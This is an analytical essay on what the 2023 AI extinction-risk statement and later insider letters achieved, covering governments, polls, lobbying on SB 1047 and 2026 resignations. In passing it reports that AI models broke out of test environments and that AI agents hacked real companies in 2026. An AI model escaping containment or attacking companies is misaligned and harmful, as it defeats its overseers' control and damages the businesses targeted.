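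That answer has since become harder to give. The signatories of the pacing statement wrote in July 2026 that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Amodei warned that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Anthropic later agreed to delay one training run by six weeks, which is a small step compared with the danger Amodei described.

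Nate Soares thinks that even the pacing statement was too timid. He went through it clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted with his own replies. The statement opens with the hope that AI could create a much better future, though "that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares called this a mild way of saying that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz also found the opening sentence the softest in the text.

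Soares and Mowshowitz disagreed more about the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would think of AI models that hack companies, while the signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the writers were right to make it so. Soares also saw no use in "security measures" against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that such measures are necessary even if they are not enough, and that people who accept the need for them may later accept more.

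Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. Soares was still glad the pacing statement existed and praised its plain admission that AI might outrun human control.

His criticism only partly applies to the 2023 statement, which explicitly named extinction as a risk but proposed no remedy. The 2026 signatories asked for a remedy, or at least for the tools to build one, without mentioning extinction. Large numbers of insiders have not yet signed a text that both names extinction and asks for a remedy.

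The superintelligence statement came close to doing both. The LessWrong post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that several of them already agree with it. Musk and Hassabis have said that they would slow down if they could, and Amodei has wished for more time. The writer finds it "awfully convenient" that they are also so sure the world could never coordinate. Amodei, at least, disagrees with the statement more than this suggests, because he has since called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. The argument works better against Hassabis, whose main objection to the pause letter was that not everyone would stop.

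Those who sign warnings and keep building usually reply that it would be a mistake for any one company to stop alone. If the most careful company stops, the others may carry on at nearly the same speed with less care. This is a serious reason for a worried executive to keep working, but a greedy one would say the same thing, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it is sincere.

Competition is a poor reason for executives to keep quiet about wanting everyone to stop. An executive can say that his company would halt if its main rivals did and if inspectors could verify it, and lose no ground by saying so. According to one reply to the LessWrong post, executives may still hesitate because people tend to see hypocrisy in anyone who calls for a halt and carries on working. A statement calling for a halt would therefore have to say plainly that the promise applies only if the others join.

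The executives would then be in the same position as Ben, each waiting for someone else to sign. An offer like this would be harder to fake than the 2023 statement, because an executive who did not want to stop would have to worry that his rivals might accept.

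## What happened afterwards and what it shows

### Did it move governments?

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, reposted the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported that he also told broadcasters he had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before.

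Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and they discussed risks including "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Britain had by then put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on the technology behind chatbots. So the statement did not introduce Sunak to the subject or cause the taskforce.

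The day after the statement's release, a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council about it. "We're taking this extremely seriously," he said (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He added that the administration had done so since taking office, and mentioned a recent White House meeting with technology executives. When a reporter raised the pause letter two months earlier, Jean-Pierre and several others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent, and she replied that the White House already had a "comprehensive blueprint". The names on the new statement may partly explain the change of tone, but the official and the question were also different, and the executives had visited in between. Neither official announced anything new.

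Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then asked lawmakers to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She also called for a global panel of experts on AI, like the one that reports on climate science, and offered start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers. The panel is the only one of these proposals that the warning could plausibly have inspired.

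The best evidence of the statement's influence is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October. Sunak quoted the statement and argued that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. Professors' signatures alone could not have supported that argument, because it depends on the developers' own admission. He then announced an AI Safety Institute, which would test new models for the government. Yet he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

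A week later his government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It had announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement. Governments rarely plan and announce an international summit in eight days, so officials had probably started work on it before the statement.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that people might have trouble controlling them, but did not mention extinction or the May 2023 statement. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten of the countries and the EU, but not China, also agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that it was important to work together on safety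 testing.

European legislators copied the declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" into the preamble of the AI Act. The statement's key word, "extinction", did not make it into the Act. Sunak used it in his speech, but it was absent from the declaration a week later.

Politicians often quote a warning to justify what they have already decided to do, and most of what these leaders announced was under way before 30 May. Drafts of the summit plan from April to June 2023 would show how much officials had decided before the statement appeared. If they made the most capable models the summit's subject only afterwards, the statement would deserve a good deal of credit. Judging by the public record, the statement gave leaders a respectable reason to talk about extinction and perhaps helped them move faster.

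That reason had not persuaded the American government to slow AI down by September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month, "We can't pause," because China would not (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Within weeks, the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and six companies had signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. These steps followed a summer in which AI agents had hacked real companies, and those hacks are a more likely cause than the 2023 statement.

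### Did it persuade the public, or distract it?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023 and weighted their answers to match the population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, cautions that Rethink Priorities and some other pollsters in this field may have agendas, but this survey used the organisers' exact words.

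The poll cannot show that the statement persuaded anyone, because nobody had asked the same question before the statement came out. But Rethink Priorities had asked 2,444 people in April how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, and it repeated that question in June. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. With samples of this size, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about two and a half points, and weighting widens that margin. Any effect the statement and its headlines had on Americans' worry was too small for these polls to detect reliably.

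In June 68% still worried only a little or not at all, though the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 15%. Few people would worry so little if they really believed the risk was that high. The most common answer was about 1%, and in April, when respondents chose between words instead of numbers, 66% had called extinction "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities warned that answers may depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 59% figure is better evidence that the statement sounds reasonable than that most Americans expected a catastrophe.

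People who disagreed with the statement most often said that other problems should come first, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, according to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Agreement may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Jobs and children were the best themes for mobilising them, and existential risk was the worst in every demographic group.

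It is easier to test whether such warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

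Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average difference between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | First test | Repeat in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
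| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only result that favours the distraction theory is the −0.42. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives on average even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051). It also did not reappear in the larger third study, whose published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Of the increases in concern about immediate harms, only the +0.18 remained significant after the correction. Both results for existential harm did too, so the headlines had an effect, though a modest one. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the length of the scale.

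These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who worry more about one danger must worry less about another. But each participant read a few headlines once, and none of them was a regulator, whereas Hanna and Bender had complained about how officials spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

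The evidence on that point is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown. But it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Experts complained before the Bletchley summit that the government was too concerned with speculative catastrophes, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, while Sunak gave his new institute bias and misinformation to study as well as extreme risks. Comparing the staff, money and parliamentary time that several governments gave to each kind of harm before and after May 2023 would give better evidence than another survey.

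### Did it bind the people who signed?

Altman had put his proposal for government licences to Congress two weeks before he signed. In June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the AI Act while Altman toured the world calling for regulation. Perrigo had obtained the European Commission's records of its dealings with the company.

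OpenAI's lobbying of the EU was not a broken promise, because it took place before the statement was written. In 2022 OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). The label would have brought duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight, and someone who fears extinction could sincerely think these were the wrong rules for GPT-3. The lobbying does show that OpenAI's public enthusiasm for regulation was a poor guide to its view of a particular law.

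California's Senate Bill 1047 was a fairer test because it proposed specific rules. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic harms and be able to shut their models down. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had collected the signatures, co-sponsored it.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and said it preferred federal regulation. The company argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits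 probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

Positions on the bill show no sign that signing the statement made a company more willing to accept rules, though five cases prove little. The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but their companies opposed the bill. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, and Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support. Among those who had not signed, Meta's leaders opposed it and Musk supported it.

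OpenAI's preference for federal rules was a respectable reason to oppose a state bill. It became less convincing in May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman at a hearing how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior government approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and a licence can be lighter than the system Cruz described. But a licence is still a form of prior approval, and Altman had volunteered the idea of licensing two years before. In 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

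Anthropic's record is also mixed. In 2026 it removed one of its core safety commitments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Mrinank Sharma, one of its safety researchers, resigned that February and said his team constantly faced pressure to "set aside what matters most". But Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) also reports that Amodei had told the Davos meeting that AI was advancing too fast and that regulation should force the industry's leaders to slow down. In June the company called for an option to slow or temporarily pause development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and released a significantly more capable model the same month.

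On Sunday 6 September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for everyone. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's understood it but felt they had to win the race. Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development came out the same month.

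Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) quotes both in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. If Marks is right, the executives who signed in 2023 probably did so at least partly out of real concern. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

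PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of test environments that summer, and that both companies paused some evaluations. Nolan adds that they took steps to pause training during the investigations. But on 28 August, nine days before Pachocki's post, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

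The statement contained no promises, so none of this breaks one. No public minutes or messages show anyone inside a company winning an argument by citing the signature, so we can't tell whether it changed anything there.

### Did it lead insiders to ask for more?

Between the 2023 statement and the superintelligence statement, employees put their names to at least three texts with policy demands.

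| Text | Date | Main request | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn" | June 2024 | Protection for employees who raise concerns about AI risks | 5 current employees among 13 signers |
| Letter on SB 1047 | September 2024 | The governor's signature on the bill | More than 100, counting former employees |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do | At least 3 |

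Seven of the 13 signatories of the first letter gave their names, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous.

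Current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the 2024 letter on SB 1047. It is the most telling of the three because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. An OpenAI researcher who signed it was contradicting her company, whereas signing the 2023 statement had meant agreeing with her chief executive. Former employees had less to lose, however, so the total number of signatories overstates how many people took the risk of contradicting their employer.

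The insiders who signed the red lines call included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Anthropic head of information security Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. Goodfellow had also signed the 2023 statement.

The number of known insiders on each list fell from 65 to 5, rose to around a hundred, fell to a handful and then to one, and jumped above 1,100 with the pacing statement. If the May 2023 statement had set off a chain like the one from Ana to Emil, we might expect each list to be longer than the last. The changes probably depend more on what each text asked for and whether employers approved than on the time since May 2023.

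Each text also had its own cause. The Right to Warn letter followed a scandal over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, including the promise that Kokotajlo had refused to make, and the SB 1047 letter responded to a bill. Still, the Right to Warn letter cited the 2023 statement in a footnote as one of several warnings by experts, so its signers found the statement useful.

By September 2026 Hubinger could give a probability and a time limit, which the statement had left out, and keep his job. The organisers had hoped to make such candour easier. But before the statement appeared, Hinton had already resigned so that he could speak freely, and the models' escapes in 2026 would have made people talk anyway.

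Matching the names on all these lists would be a start, but it would not show whether the 2023 statement led people to sign later letters, since people who worry a lot about AI would sign many of them anyway. A more informative test would compare employees the organisers approached in 2023 with similar colleagues they never reached. If the first group was later more likely to sign the letter on SB 1047, the statement probably had some effect.
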